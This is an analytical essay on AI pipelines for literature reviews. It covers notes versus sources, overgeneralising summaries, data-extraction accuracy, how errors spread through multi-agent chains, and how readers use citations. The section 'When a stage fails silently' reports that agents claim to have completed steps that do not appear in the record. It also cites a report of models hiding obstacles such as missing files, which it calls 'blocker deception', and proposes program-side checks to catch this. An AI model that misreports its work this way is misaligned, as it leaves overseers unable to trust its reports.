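In a literature review, reference lists can show how papers are linked, so a model doesn't have to infer those links. An algorithm could use them to suggest groups of papers to compare, while a model reads the papers and describes how their findings differ. A topic search should supplement the groups, since papers from separate fields may share no references.

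The York experiment did not test whether grouping papers by shared references reduces unsupported claims, because its descriptions covered whole groups and its metrics did not check individual statements. Researchers could test this by replacing the model's themes in DeepSurvey with these groups and measuring citation recall against the full papers, especially for claims that cite several papers.

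## What is lost when the writer reads notes instead of sources?

A system can use an intermediate representation as an *index* that leads the writing model to passages in the sources, or as a *substitute* that the model reads instead of those passages. HippoRAG 2 uses its graph as an index. SurveyX uses its attribute trees as a substitute, and DeepSurvey does the same with its notes when writing first drafts.

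Suppose a paper on urban forestry contains the sentence "Until 2018, the city replaced every street tree that died." A model reading the paper notes, "The city replaces every street tree that dies." A second model copies the note into a report and cites the paper. The statement is false because the policy ended in 2018, but checking the report against the note won't reveal the error because the two match exactly. If the system had used the note to find the passage in the paper, the second model would have received the original sentence, with its date.

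An index can fail too. The paper might describe the policy on one page and mention its end on another. A search that returned only the description would lead the writer to the same false statement, despite reading the source itself. A careful note on the whole paper could have included both facts.

### A graph that leads back to the text

*When Is Graph Structure Worth Its Cost?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes EffiRAG, which uses a graph mainly as an index to passages. A model reads each passage once, lists its entities and relations, and links each one to the passage. For each question, the system searches both the graph and the passages, follows the graph's links, and selects up to 3,000 tokens of material. The writing model receives the selected passages along with the relations that led to them. The team keeps the passages because a short relation can omit dates, negations,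 conditions or uncertainty.

The most relevant experiment removed the source passages from a test version of the system. GPT-4o-mini compared the two versions' answers to 120 questions, judging each pair twice with the order reversed the second time. It preferred the version with passages in 195 of the 240 judgments and the version without them in 44, with one tie. Compressing the text before the answering model read it also made the answers worse, with the uncompressed version winning 170 to 70.

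The first result could be due to the amount of text rather than its original wording. The writing model received about 3,800 characters per question without the passages, and around 32,000 in most versions that kept them. A fairer test would replace the passages with notes of the same length.

The team also compared the main version of EffiRAG with other systems. The costs cover the language-model calls for processing 20 documents and answering all 120 questions. A system won a question only if the judge preferred its answer in both orders of presentation.

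| Compared with EffiRAG | EffiRAG won | Other system won | No clear winner | Other system's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightRAG | 93 | 7 | 20 | $0.95 |
| PathRAG, another graph system | 39 | 26 | 55 | $0.95 |
| Plain retrieval | 58 | 15 | 47 | $0.14 |
| Keyword and embedding search | 43 | 21 | 56 | $0.15 |
| EffiRAG with a graph built without a language model | 44 | 26 | 50 | $0.23 |

EffiRAG cost $0.41, less than half as much as LightRAG but about three times as much as plain retrieval. It took 1,163 seconds to answer all the questions, compared with 888 for LightRAG. With up to 20 documents per subject, a version that skipped less informative passages cost $3.24, compared with $14.61 for LightRAG, and still won 76 questions to 11.

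These results measure preference. The judge saw only the question and the two answers, so it could not tell whether a source supported a claim, and a fluent answer with a false date could easily win. A language model also wrote the questions. Longer answers may have had an advantage. Counting unclear results as half a win, EffiRAG scored 0.86 against LightRAG overall but 0.68 when the two answers had similar lengths. On 300 questions with known answers, EffiRAG gave the exact answer 46% of the time and HippoRAG 2 45%. A small difference is unsurprising, since both give the writing model original passages.

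### How summaries broaden findings

Studies of single summaries give a better idea of what is lost when a summary replaces its source. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category instead of the people studied, used the present tense, or recommended an action.

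In one example, researchers found that weekly doses of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group, but omitted the dose, the duration and the comparison with a placebo.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many of the summaries contained one. The accuracy prompt included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

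| Model | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

The accuracy prompt made the problem worse for every model tested with it except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Mohammadi found that an instruction can nearly eliminate unsupported claims, but that instruction was more specific. It told the models what to do when the text lacked an answer, whereas a general request for accuracy doesn't mention dates, doses or study populations. Even with the specific instruction, Mohammadi's models overstated their sources.

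Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced twice as many generalised conclusions as the abstracts contained, and the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.064). The safer conclusion is that the Claude models did better than the others but may still generalise more than the originals.

The measure also counts some harmless changes. It treats changing "did not result in" to "does not increase" in a sentence about coffee and heartbeats as an overgeneralisation, although many readers would accept the change. The researchers did not judge whether the broader conclusions were justified. Still, condensing a paper does not have to broaden its claims. Experts writing for *NEJM Journal Watch*, which summarises medical research for doctors, did not significantly broaden the findings of the 100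 full articles that both they and the models summarised. The models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a generalised conclusion compared with the experts' summaries.

*Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests that models may overuse sweeping statements because they rate such statements as more credible than they are. Training may also contribute if raters prefer confident answers.

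### Newer models and changes in certainty

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a related problem in *From 'May' to 'Is'*. Five models rewrote 397 single-sentence scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. GPT-5.4-mini then judged whether the original or the rewrite expressed more certainty.

Averaged across the tasks, GPT-5.4-nano changed the certainty in 30% of its rewrites and Llama 3.3 70B in 49%, with the other three models in between. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to increase certainty as to reduce it. When they only had to paraphrase a scientific finding, which is close to what a note-taking model does, they changed its certainty in 38% to 64% of cases. In one example, a radiology report gave lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding, and the paraphrase presented it as the cause.

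The 129 human annotators showed low agreement about how certain a sentence sounds (0.25, where 1 is perfect). The judge matched their average ratings better than a typical annotator did (a correlation of 0.47 against 0.34). This is enough to show a general tendency, but many of the individual changes could be slight or debatable. The test also used mostly small models, so it doesn't show how the strongest current models would do.

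The two studies give conflicting evidence on whether setting a model's temperature (the randomness of its word choices) to zero helps. Peters and Chin-Yee found that it cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%. Belem and colleagues found that always choosing the most likely next token, which amounts to the same setting, more often changed the certainty of claims. The studies measured different things, so both results could be right. A note-taking system that used this setting might record which population was studied but drop the word "may".

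Neither study tested notes with separate headings for conditions and limits. Such headings might preserve details that an ordinary summary drops, but a writing model could still copy the result and omit the limits.

### When one summary covers several documents

Comparing a cluster of documents also requires working out which findings they share. In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) asked five models to summarise what 2 to 10 synthetic documents contained on a given topic. The documents came with lists of the points they contained, so the researchers could check each summary point against the lists. On average, up to 45% of the points in summaries of news articles and up to 75% in summaries of conversations had no match in the lists.

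Few of the points that Belem and colleagues call hallucinations were invented. They checked over 700 by hand. In news summaries, at most 9% of the errors were fabrications, and between 9% and 37% misrepresented a detail, for example by turning one person's opinion into a general claim. Most errors were too generic, repetitive or off topic.

The models had more trouble when asked to include only points that appeared in more than one document. In that task, between 59% and 67% of the errors were points that the documents did not share. In a literature review, this mistake could result in one study's finding being attributed to "several studies".

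When the documents contained nothing on the requested topic, GPT-4o still wrote a summary up to 44% of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo up to 79%. These models are old, and current ones may do this less often. Summaries that covered more documents also left out more of the relevant points, an error that citation recall can't detect.

### How accurate are the fields in a note?

Many notes resemble the tables that researchers fill in for a systematic review, with fields for sample size, method and result. *Data extraction by generative artificial intelligence* (Jansen, Liebenow et al., 2025) tested eight models on this task. The models extracted 312,329 data points from 2,179 psychology studies, and the researchers compared these data points with data that people had extracted for 22 published reviews.

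In *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis* (Macnamara, 2026), the models' accuracy was excellent on every metric for 12% of the 186 variables and unacceptable on every metric for 20%. Accuracy varied much more between variables than between models. The models did better on a study's context than on the figures needed to calculate effect sizes, which are often what a review most needs. Accuracy was higher for variables described in more detail. Macnamara notes that the models took less than an hour in total, while a person would have needed more than 6,500 hours.

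Newer models are good at extracting facts that papers state explicitly. *Automating data extraction in meta-research* (Simsa, Buts and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on extracting 18 variables from 43 psychology papers. Claude 4.6 Opus was correct 91.3% of the time and GPT-5.2 88.7%. Across all five models, accuracy was 98% for sample size but only 73% for the software packages used to estimate the statistical models, which papers often described less directly.

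These figures may slightly overstate the models' accuracy. The researchers rechecked the human data only where most models had been marked wrong, so the corrections would mostly have raised the models' scores. But the recheck also found errors in the human data, and Simsa and colleagues cite a median error rate of about 25% for human coders. A model's notes may therefore be no less accurate than a person's, at least for fields like these.

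Other tests show similar differences between fields. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026), GPT-5.0 matched human coders on 85% of free-text fields but only 66% of multiple-choice fields across 536 papers. GPT-4.1 matched them on 82% and 58%. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, the older ChatGPT-4o extracted 82% of background details without error but only 64% of outcome data.

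Outright invention seems less common than these errors. *Automated Review Generation Method Based on Large Language Models* (2024) checked a sample of its system's notes on chemistry papers by hand and found no fabricated conclusions. When a later stage collected data from the notes, its errors typically paired a correct number with the wrong unit or definition.

A missing entry is usually safer than a wrong one, because a writer can see that the field is empty and return to the paper. *What level of automation is “good enough”?* (Li, Mathrani and Susnjak, 2026) found that models usually extracted correct data but often omitted key information, some of which was recovered with prompts tailored to the task. But in *AI-Assisted Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews in Education* (2025), older models were more likely to enter wrong data than to wrongly report that information was missing.

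### When only the abstract is available

Many papers are behind paywalls, so a system may have to work from their abstracts. An abstract leaves out details and may state the main result more strongly than the rest of the paper does.

In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) used the model GPT-OSS 120B to rate how strongly each section of 14,149 articles from eight journals stated the main result. In six of the journals, the claims were weakest in the discussion section and stronger in the abstract. In the humanities and social science journals, the sections stated the result with similar strength.

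All the articles came from one publisher, and nobody checked the ratings by hand. The model also rated all the sections of an article together, so one rating could have influenced another. But the direction of the finding is plausible, because researchers usually explain what could be wrong with their result in the discussion section.

Machine-learning abstracts may also be getting less cautious. *SciZoom* (2026) compared abstracts from before and after language models came into wide use. Words such as "may" and "suggest" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, while assertive words such as "prove" and "show" hardly changed. This may be because researchers are using models that remove cautious words, but the comparison can't establish the cause.

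If a review copies an overstated claim from an abstract, a judge that reads only the abstract will find the claim fully supported. A system can reduce this risk by labeling each note as based on the full text or only the abstract and passing that label to the writing model. When it has seen only the abstract, it should also mark the limitations field "unknown" instead of leaving it blank.

### Must the writer have notes because papers are too long?

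Yang and colleagues argue that giving the writing model less text reduces hallucination. But a system can also shorten the input by selecting passages instead of rewriting them.

Input limits are also higher than they were. Jaaouine and King (2025) worked with abstracts in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation* because they expected full papers to exceed a 4,096-token input limit. DeepSurvey's limit is more than 100 times as high.

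Shortening the input can also reduce the quality of answers. When EffiRAG limited the selected material to 1,500 tokens, its answers won only 21% of comparisons with answers written from the full context. The figure rose to 37% at 3,000 tokens and 38% at 4,500. This suggests the model made good use of the longer text, though the collection was small and the judge again did not check claims against sources.

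Passages can't fully replace notes when a claim compares many studies. A system could make the comparison from notes, then use them to find the relevant source passages and read those before writing the sentence. The notes would then replace the sources only for planning.

### Keeping the original wording in the note

A simpler way to combine notes and sources is to store quotations in the notes. The note on the urban forestry paper could contain both the summary, "The city replaces every street tree that dies," and the original sentence, which begins "Until 2018". The writing model would then have the date, and a checker could spot the summary's error without opening the paper.

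Simsa and colleagues required a quotation for every extracted value and told the models to answer "check" when they were unsure. They report that the quotations made checking much more efficient. However, they did not test a version without quotations, so the high accuracy can't be credited to the quotations. Elicit, a company that sells a literature-review tool, links each extracted value to a quotation, table or figure. It advertises 96% accuracy for methods, participants and interventions, but this figure doesn't cover study results, which other studies found harder to extract.

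Notes can include quotations and still be short. One 25-word quotation for each of ten fields would add about 330 tokens per paper, or around 2,700 for the eight papers behind a typical DeepSurvey subsection, compared with 80,000 tokens in the papers themselves.

There is also weak evidence that repeating the source's wording helps a model stay close to it. Jaaouine and King had six models summarise eight abstracts. When the prompts repeated one or two sentences from the abstract, the summaries shared more words with it. Repeating randomly chosen sentences also increased the overlap, so the choice of sentence may matter less than the repetition. But they measured shared words, not false claims, and a summary can copy most of a sentence and still omit a qualifier such as "until 2018".

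A program can confirm that a quotation appears in the paper, as Agarwal and colleagues did when ranking papers, but not that the model chose the right quotation. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), a model searched for relevant excerpts using two versions of a prompt. Together, they found 24 of the excerpts a human reviewer had chosen, but only one excerpt appeared in both sets. A system could therefore run the extraction several times and keep all the relevant quotations. It could also require two quotations for each finding, one that states the result and one that limits it, since the two may be pages apart.

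## How do errors travel through the stages, and where can they be caught?

If a note drops the words "until 2018", a checker can still find the error by comparing the note with the source sentence. The error is much harder to trace once another model has used the note to compare cities and write a paragraph about their policies. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, followed errors like this through a chain of four agents that write financial reports.

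### From a false figure to an approved report

The first agent, the Researcher, extracts figures from companies' filings with the US securities regulator. The Analyst calculates growth rates and ratios from those figures. The Writer turns the analysis into 300 to 500 words of prose, and the Reviewer checks that the prose is consistent. Each later agent receives only the previous agent's text, so only the Researcher has access to the filings.

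Suppose the Researcher gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion, when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The Analyst calculates that costs rose by 8.3%. The Writer describes serious cost pressures and adds disrupted supply chains as the cause. The Reviewer then approves the report as a "well-structured analysis with sound reasoning". Correcting the figure would no longer be enough, because the analysis and explanation depend on it. A rise of 8.3% to $71.2 billion implies costs of about $65.7 billion the year before, so the true figure means costs fell by about 4% and the report explains a rise that didn't happen.

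To measure how often errors survive, Singh and Pawar used 140 questions from FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings with expert answers. After the Researcher finished, a program altered two or three numbers per question, 346 in all. It changed amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

Two checkers then looked for the altered numbers in each agent's text. One was GPT-4o, which flagged claims that seemed suspicious without having any sources to check them against. The other was a matching program that compared the numbers with the correct answers, the evidence from the filings and the Researcher's original text.

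| Text checked | Found by GPT-4o | Found by matching | Found by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer's | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Detection by both checkers fell most when the Analyst turned the figures into growth rates and ratios. Singh and Pawar conclude that errors become harder to detect as they change form. But agents also leave numbers out, and a checker can't detect an altered number that is missing from the text. In a later run with no checks and a different model, 96.8% of the altered numbers appeared in the Researcher's text and only 60.7% in the final report.

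If the first pipeline lost numbers at the same rate, GPT-4o found about 74% of those present at the start and 84% of those present at the end. These estimates are rough, because GPT-4o may also have flagged conclusions drawn from a missing number. Still, the fall from 72.0% to 50.9% is only weak evidence that the surviving errors were harder to spot.

### What a reviewer without sources can test

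Two versions of the Boeing report, one based on $63.1 billion and the other on $71.2 billion, would be equally consistent if the arithmetic in both were correct. A reviewer who had only the report couldn't tell which version matched the filing. They could catch the false figure only if it conflicted with something else in the report, or with what they remembered or found plausible.

Singh and Pawar's results for different kinds of numbers fit this explanation. They gave several models the Researcher's text without the sources, and detection ranged from 51% for Llama 3 70B to 87% for Qwen3.5-397B. The four models with separate results for each kind of number caught 71% to 98% of the altered percentages but only 49% to 86% of the altered dollar amounts. A profit margin 12 points too high often looks odd, while a large company's costs can be 15% too high and still look normal. Smaller errors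 would probably be harder to catch. Singh and Pawar don't report how many correct figures the models flagged, so a high detection rate may partly reflect a tendency to flag figures whether or not they are correct.

A reviewer of a literature survey could notice that two sections report different cooling effects for the same study, 12 °C and 8 °C. Without the study, the reviewer can't tell which is right, and might make the survey consistent by changing the correct figure. If both sections omit the word "asphalt", comparing them won't reveal the omission.

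### The Markov model

In their third experiment, Singh and Pawar compared three versions of the pipeline, using Gemini 2.5 Flash for the agents. The first had no checks. The second had one check, after the Reviewer, that could flag errors but not correct them. The third had a check at each of the three handoffs between agents, which flagged false numbers and gave the next agent the correct values.

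| | No checks | Check at the end | Checks at handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered numbers left in the report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports with no altered numbers left | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score, out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar describe the error's path as a *Markov process*, a chain of states in which the probability of each move depends only on the current state. The states are a raw fact, a derived figure, a narrative claim and an invisible error. For the probability that an error moves to the next state, they use the share of errors that the check at that handoff missed. These shares were 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%, and the model multiplies them to predict how many errors survive:

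0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106, or 10.6%

The measured figure was 16.2%. Singh and Pawar attribute the difference to the program failing to match numbers that an agent rounded or reformatted. They advise placing the first check immediately after the Researcher and the next after the Analyst. They consider a check after the Writer not worth running when resources are limited.

The 89.3% escape rate overstates how often the last check missed errors it could have caught. The published confidence intervals imply that each percentage is a share of all 346 errors, including those no longer in the text. Only about a quarter of the altered numbers were still in the Writer's text, so the last check could not have caught many more than that. Of the altered numbers still present, the three checks caught about 78%, 74% and 43%. The last check was still the weakest, missing about 57% of the errors it could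 have caught.

Multiplying the probabilities also wrongly assumes that the checks miss errors independently. The first check caught 75.4% of the errors and all three together caught 76.9%, so the later checks found only about 5 of the 85 that the first had missed. The same program run three times mostly misses the same errors, so a different kind of check would probably catch more of them.

The experiment also provides little evidence about checking at the end, because the final check could not change the report and so could not reduce its errors. A fairer test would send the flagged report back for correction. Doing so might help a good deal, since the matching program found 67.1% of the altered numbers in the Reviewer's text in the first experiment.

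The checks at handoffs added about 0.9 seconds in total and used no language model. Only one of their 266 interventions flagged a correct value. However, the program had a list of reference values to compare with, and no such list exists for most claims in a literature review. In 87 of the 266 cases, the next agent removed the false number without adding the correct one.

The lower quality score may partly reflect those gaps. But the 0.23 difference between no checks and checks at handoffs could easily be due to chance, because scores differed by 0.28 even between the two versions whose reports no check could alter.

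### When an added stage helps and when it harms

Suppose that a model writing directly from papers gets 20% of its claims wrong. (The rates here are invented.) Adding notes makes the writing easier, so the model now gets only 10% wrong when the note is correct. But 8% of the notes are wrong, and the writer always repeats their errors. A claim is correct only if both stages get it right:

share wrong = 1 − (0.92 × 0.90) = 17.2%

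The notes therefore reduce the error rate in this example. If 15% of the notes were wrong, however, the final error rate would be 1 − (0.85 × 0.90), or 23.5%, which is worse than writing without notes. Notes stop helping once about 11% of them are wrong. A check that corrected half of the errors in the 15% case would leave 7.5% of the notes wrong and lower the final error rate to 16.8%, which is better than writing without notes.

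A revision stage works differently because it can repair claims as well as spoil them. Let *x* be the share of claims that are wrong before revision, *d* the share of wrong claims that it corrects and *h* the share of correct claims that it makes wrong. Then:

share wrong afterwards = *x*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *x*)*h*

If revision corrects 30% of wrong claims and makes 2% of correct ones wrong, it reduces the error rate of a draft with 20% of its claims wrong to 15.6%. But it raises a 4% error rate to 4.7%, because that draft has many more correct claims to spoil than wrong ones to fix. The break-even error rate is *h* ÷ (*h* + *d*), where *h* is the share of correct claims made wrong and *d* is the share of wrong claims corrected. Here it is 6.25%. If *h* and *d* stay the same, repeating the revision moves any draft's error rate towards that level. A revision loop that helps a weak writing model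 could therefore make a stronger model's drafts worse.

### Checking the note, the paragraph or the finished text

Checking a claim early helps because the claim is still close to its source, while a late check can also catch errors introduced in later stages. Which advantage matters more depends on where the errors begin.

Suppose a system writes notes, compares them and then writes the text. Suppose also that a check finds 92% of the errors in the notes but only 67% of those in the finished text, roughly the rates for Singh and Pawar's matching program. The table gives the share of claims that are wrong at the end, assuming that the system corrects every error the check finds, the check raises no false alarms and later stages never repair earlier mistakes.

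| Checks | 5% errors at every stage | 15% errors in notes, 2% at each later stage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3% | 18.4% |
| Notes only | 10.1% | 5.1% |
| Finished text only | 4.7% | 6.1% |
| Both | 3.3% | 1.7% |

When errors arise evenly across the stages, checking the finished text works much better than checking the notes, even though it finds a smaller share of the errors. When most errors arise in the notes, checking the notes works slightly better. Singh and Pawar introduced every error right after the first stage, so their experiment could not show the value of catching errors that begin later. The last row is somewhat optimistic. If the second check missed everything the first missed, the results would be 3.6% and 2.5%.

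Checking the notes before drafting also helps when several sections use them, because one correction fixes the claim everywhere. After drafting, the same error may be in a comparison table, two sections and the conclusion. Even when the notes are correct, the writer can still make a faulty comparison, such as comparing road temperatures with air temperatures.

A check on each paragraph can catch errors in both the note and the writing, if the checker reads the source. The system can then rewrite the paragraph before later sections build on it. DeepSurvey checks its citations at this stage. A check on the finished text can also find contradictions between sections, but errors are harder to repair by then.

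Zhang and colleagues make a similar argument for SGMC, which checks the work at every stage, saying that accumulated errors make a finished review hard to repair. In their example, GPT-4.1 wrote a review of recognising emotions from the brain's electrical activity, and the draft strayed from the topic because the search had missed relevant papers. Comparing notes with sources would not have caught this, because the notes could all have been accurate. The system would have needed to check the search results before outlining.

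The ablation doesn't show where checks should go, because it didn't include a version that reviewed only the finished text. The full system took an average of 8.45 minutes to produce an 8,000-token review.

Checking the notes can take less reading than checking the finished text. With 68 papers of about 10,000 tokens each, a judge would read 680,000 tokens to compare every note with its paper. Checking a finished survey with 80 citations would take 800,000 tokens if the judge read the whole cited paper each time. Links to exact passages would greatly reduce both figures, but a judge that reads only the linked passage could miss a limitation stated elsewhere in the paper.

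### Tracing an unsupported claim to its stage

A check on the finished text can show that a claim lacks support without showing where the error began. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes a method for locating the origin of the error, which requires the system to have stored every intermediate output and a record of the texts used to produce each one.

VeriTrail starts with a claim in the finished text and works backwards. A model searches the texts used in the last stage for sentences that support or contradict the claim, then judges whether the claim is fully supported. The method repeats this with the texts from which those were made, and so on back to the sources. The model selects sentences by number, and a program discards any number that doesn't match a sentence, so the model can't cite an invented sentence as evidence.

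VeriTrail would find support in the note, but not in the paper, for the claim that a city replaces every street tree that dies, so it would place the error in the note-taking stage. If the note had included "until 2018" and the survey had left it out, VeriTrail would place the error in the writing stage.

The method checks a claim against all the texts together because a claim may depend on more than one. For example, the statement that only one of six studies measured deaths depends on the notes for all six, so checking it against each note separately would wrongly flag it.

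Metropolitansky and Larson tested VeriTrail on two multi-stage processes. In one, a model summarised 22 books by repeatedly combining shorter summaries. In the other, GraphRAG answered 20 questions from 1,479 news articles. People labelled 734 claims from the book summaries and 560 from the answers.

The table compares VeriTrail with two simpler approaches. One searches the sources for relevant passages, and the other gives a model the whole book or as many articles as fit. VeriTrail can stop after one verdict that a claim lacks full support, or keep looking until it has three such verdicts in a row. "Caught" is the share of unsupported claims that a method flagged, and "false alarms" is the share of supported claims it flagged.

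| Method | Books: caught | Books: false alarms | News: caught | News: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, one verdict | 86.5% | 17.2% | 89.8% | 23.8% |
| VeriTrail, three verdicts | 70.8% | 3.6% | 55.9% | 3.3% |
| Passage search | 69.8% | 16.7% | 57.5% | 9.5% |
| Whole text, GPT-4.1 Mini | 17.7% | 1.3% | 29.1% | 6.2% |
| Whole text, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 31.2% | 9.7% | 70.1% | 54.9% |

With three verdicts, VeriTrail caught about as many unsupported claims as passage search but raised far fewer false alarms. The table shows passage search at its best setting. Both methods used GPT-4o, and newer models may do better. Giving a model all the source text at once worked badly. Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in all the news articles, but it flagged more than half of the supported claims about them as unsupported. On the books, it caught less than a third of the unsupported claims.

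False alarms matter because most claims are supported. The scores imply that about 14 of every 100 claims in the book summaries lacked full support. VeriTrail's stricter setting would catch about 12 of them but also flag 15 supported claims. The more lenient setting would catch 10 and flag 3 supported claims. If a system deleted everything the stricter setting flagged, it would lose more supported claims than unsupported ones. That setting makes more sense when a person or another model rereads each flagged claim.

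Metropolitansky and Larson describe VeriTrail as cost-effective even though it checks more text than the simpler methods. The human labels cover the final claims, so they test whether VeriTrail finds unsupported claims, but not whether it identifies the right stage.

### When a stage fails silently

These checks assume that each stage did its work, even if badly. But a stage can also skip the work and still produce normal-looking output. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a study of agents in industrial workflows, separates errors visible in a single step from those visible only in the full record. One of its categories includes an agent that claims to have completed a step that does not appear in the record.

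Recent models may also fail to report what stopped them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that, in two tests, both models left out obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI says that extra instructions in its coding agent, Codex, substantially reduce these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the models, calls the problem "blocker deception". Mowshowitz (2026) relays the system card's finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

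A note-taking model that can't open a paper might do the same, filling in the note from the title, the abstract or memory without recording that the full text was missing. This is an inference from OpenAI's results, since the tests didn't measure it. If it happened with 5% of the 68 papers behind a survey, the evidence base would still contain 68 notes with valid links, but three or four of them would describe papers that no model had read.

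Some of these notes might be accurate, especially for famous papers. For an obscure paper, the model would have to guess the sample size or the limitations, and later stages would treat the guesses as findings. A consistency check would not reveal the problem. A checking model might also fail to open the same file and not report the failure.

The system therefore shouldn't depend on the model to report the failure. The program that fetches the papers can record in each note whether the file opened and how much text it contained. Length alone isn't enough, because a file that opens may contain only a login page. Requiring quotations adds a second test, since a model that never received the paper can rarely quote it exactly. If the program can't find the quotations in the stored text, it can mark the paper as unread and withhold the note from the writing model.

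## What do readers, human or machine, gain from the evidence base?

Automatic checks miss some errors, so the value of source links depends partly on whether readers follow them.

### What researchers say about checking

*From Verification Burden to Trusted Collaboration* (Nogueira, Geyer and colleagues, December 2025) reports interviews with eight researchers who already used language models in their writing. Four worked in computer science, two in biology, one in English and one in political science. The researchers did not trust models to find related work or summarise it accurately. "I wish I could trust it, but I can't," said one biologist, who used these tools daily.

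The interviewees therefore alternated between generating and verifying. A model suggested papers, and the researcher checked that they existed and were relevant. The model summarised them, and the researcher compared the summaries with the papers. After the model drafted or polished a passage, the researcher had to check it again, because rewriting could change a claim's meaning or move a citation to a different statement. The interviewees often used a separate tool or chat for each step, and nothing recorded which claims they had already verified.

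An evidence base could record where each statement came from. Nogueira and colleagues recommend linking every statement to its source paragraph, figure or result, and one person they interviewed already valued Google's NotebookLM for linking to the relevant place in a paper. But the study covers only eight early users describing their own habits, and the team has not yet built or tested the system it proposes.

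Other researchers admit to checking much less. In a survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 13 of 75 AI users said they cited suggested papers without reading them. Of 30 peer reviewers, 23 said they did not thoroughly check references. These are also self-reports, and the true rates could be higher because people may be reluctant to admit careless habits.

### Do readers open citations?

Experiments that record behaviour suggest that most readers rarely check citations. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Answers had zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. Some groups saw citations to relevant web pages, and others saw citations to random pages from earlier participants' questions. Each citation appeared as a number, and hovering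 over it revealed the web address.

Participants hovered over a citation in only 193 (about 10%) of the 1,976 answers that had citations. Yet they trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and one citation raised trust as much as five did. The test for this comparison treated each person's ten ratings as independent, so it overstates the strength of the evidence.

Participants trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. Those who never hovered over a citation saw only a number and couldn't have known the difference, so this result probably comes from the minority who looked, or from chance differences between the groups. When participants checked a random citation, their trust averaged 7.55, about the same as for answers without citations (7.73). Checking a random citation may therefore cancel the trust it adds, but people may also be more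 likely to check answers they already doubt.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, in which 4,927 US adults saw answers taken from Google's AI Overviews, with or without references. Broken or invented references raised trust as much as valid ones. The increase was statistically significant for only three of the nine topics.

The two experiments' results may differ because an address about an unrelated subject is easy to recognise, while an invented reference on the right subject looks genuine. Models usually produce references that look genuine in this way, so Li and Aral's result is more relevant to fabricated references.

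Participants in that experiment who saw references clicked more and spent longer on the answers than those who saw none. On average, though, this extra checking did not make them trust bad references less than good ones.

Readers may check few references even when asked to judge accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to evaluate answers from nine AI systems. The students checked ChatGPT's references most, hovering over about 22% of them and clicking on about 12%. They mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5, even for systems whose references were less accurate.

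All three experiments used short answers to general questions, and participants had little to lose if an answer was wrong. A researcher who will put their name on a literature review has more reason to check its claims.

### Do more detailed links help researchers?

In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested more detailed links with 26 researchers and engineers at NASA. PaperTrail divides a chatbot's answer into separate claims and matches them with claims and evidence extracted from the source papers. It marks claims that seem unsupported and lists relevant claims that the answer left out, which ordinary citations can't do.

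The participants used a chatbot to help check and edit two 300-word model-written drafts about Mars exploration. They used PaperTrail for one draft and, for the other, an ordinary interface that showed the source's original wording when they clicked on a sentence.

| Average | Source passages | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model, out of 7 | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of edited text to draft (1 = unchanged) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
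| Confidence in the edited text, out of 7 | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability score | 5.05 | 4.48 |
| Clicks on source features | 8.3 | 12.5 |

Only the differences in trust and usability were statistically significant. PaperTrail made the participants more sceptical, but they did not edit the draft more. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning a complicated interface in limited time left participants with less attention for editing. The system also took around 90 seconds to answer a new question.

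However, the team measured how many words changed, not whether the final text was more accurate, and a one-word edit can correct a false claim.

The ordinary interface also showed source passages, so the experiment compares two kinds of link and doesn't test whether links are better than none. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite an earlier study by Kim and others in which verifiable sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers. So there is some evidence that sources help, but not that dividing them into individual claims helps further.

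### Giving the reader the tables as well as the text

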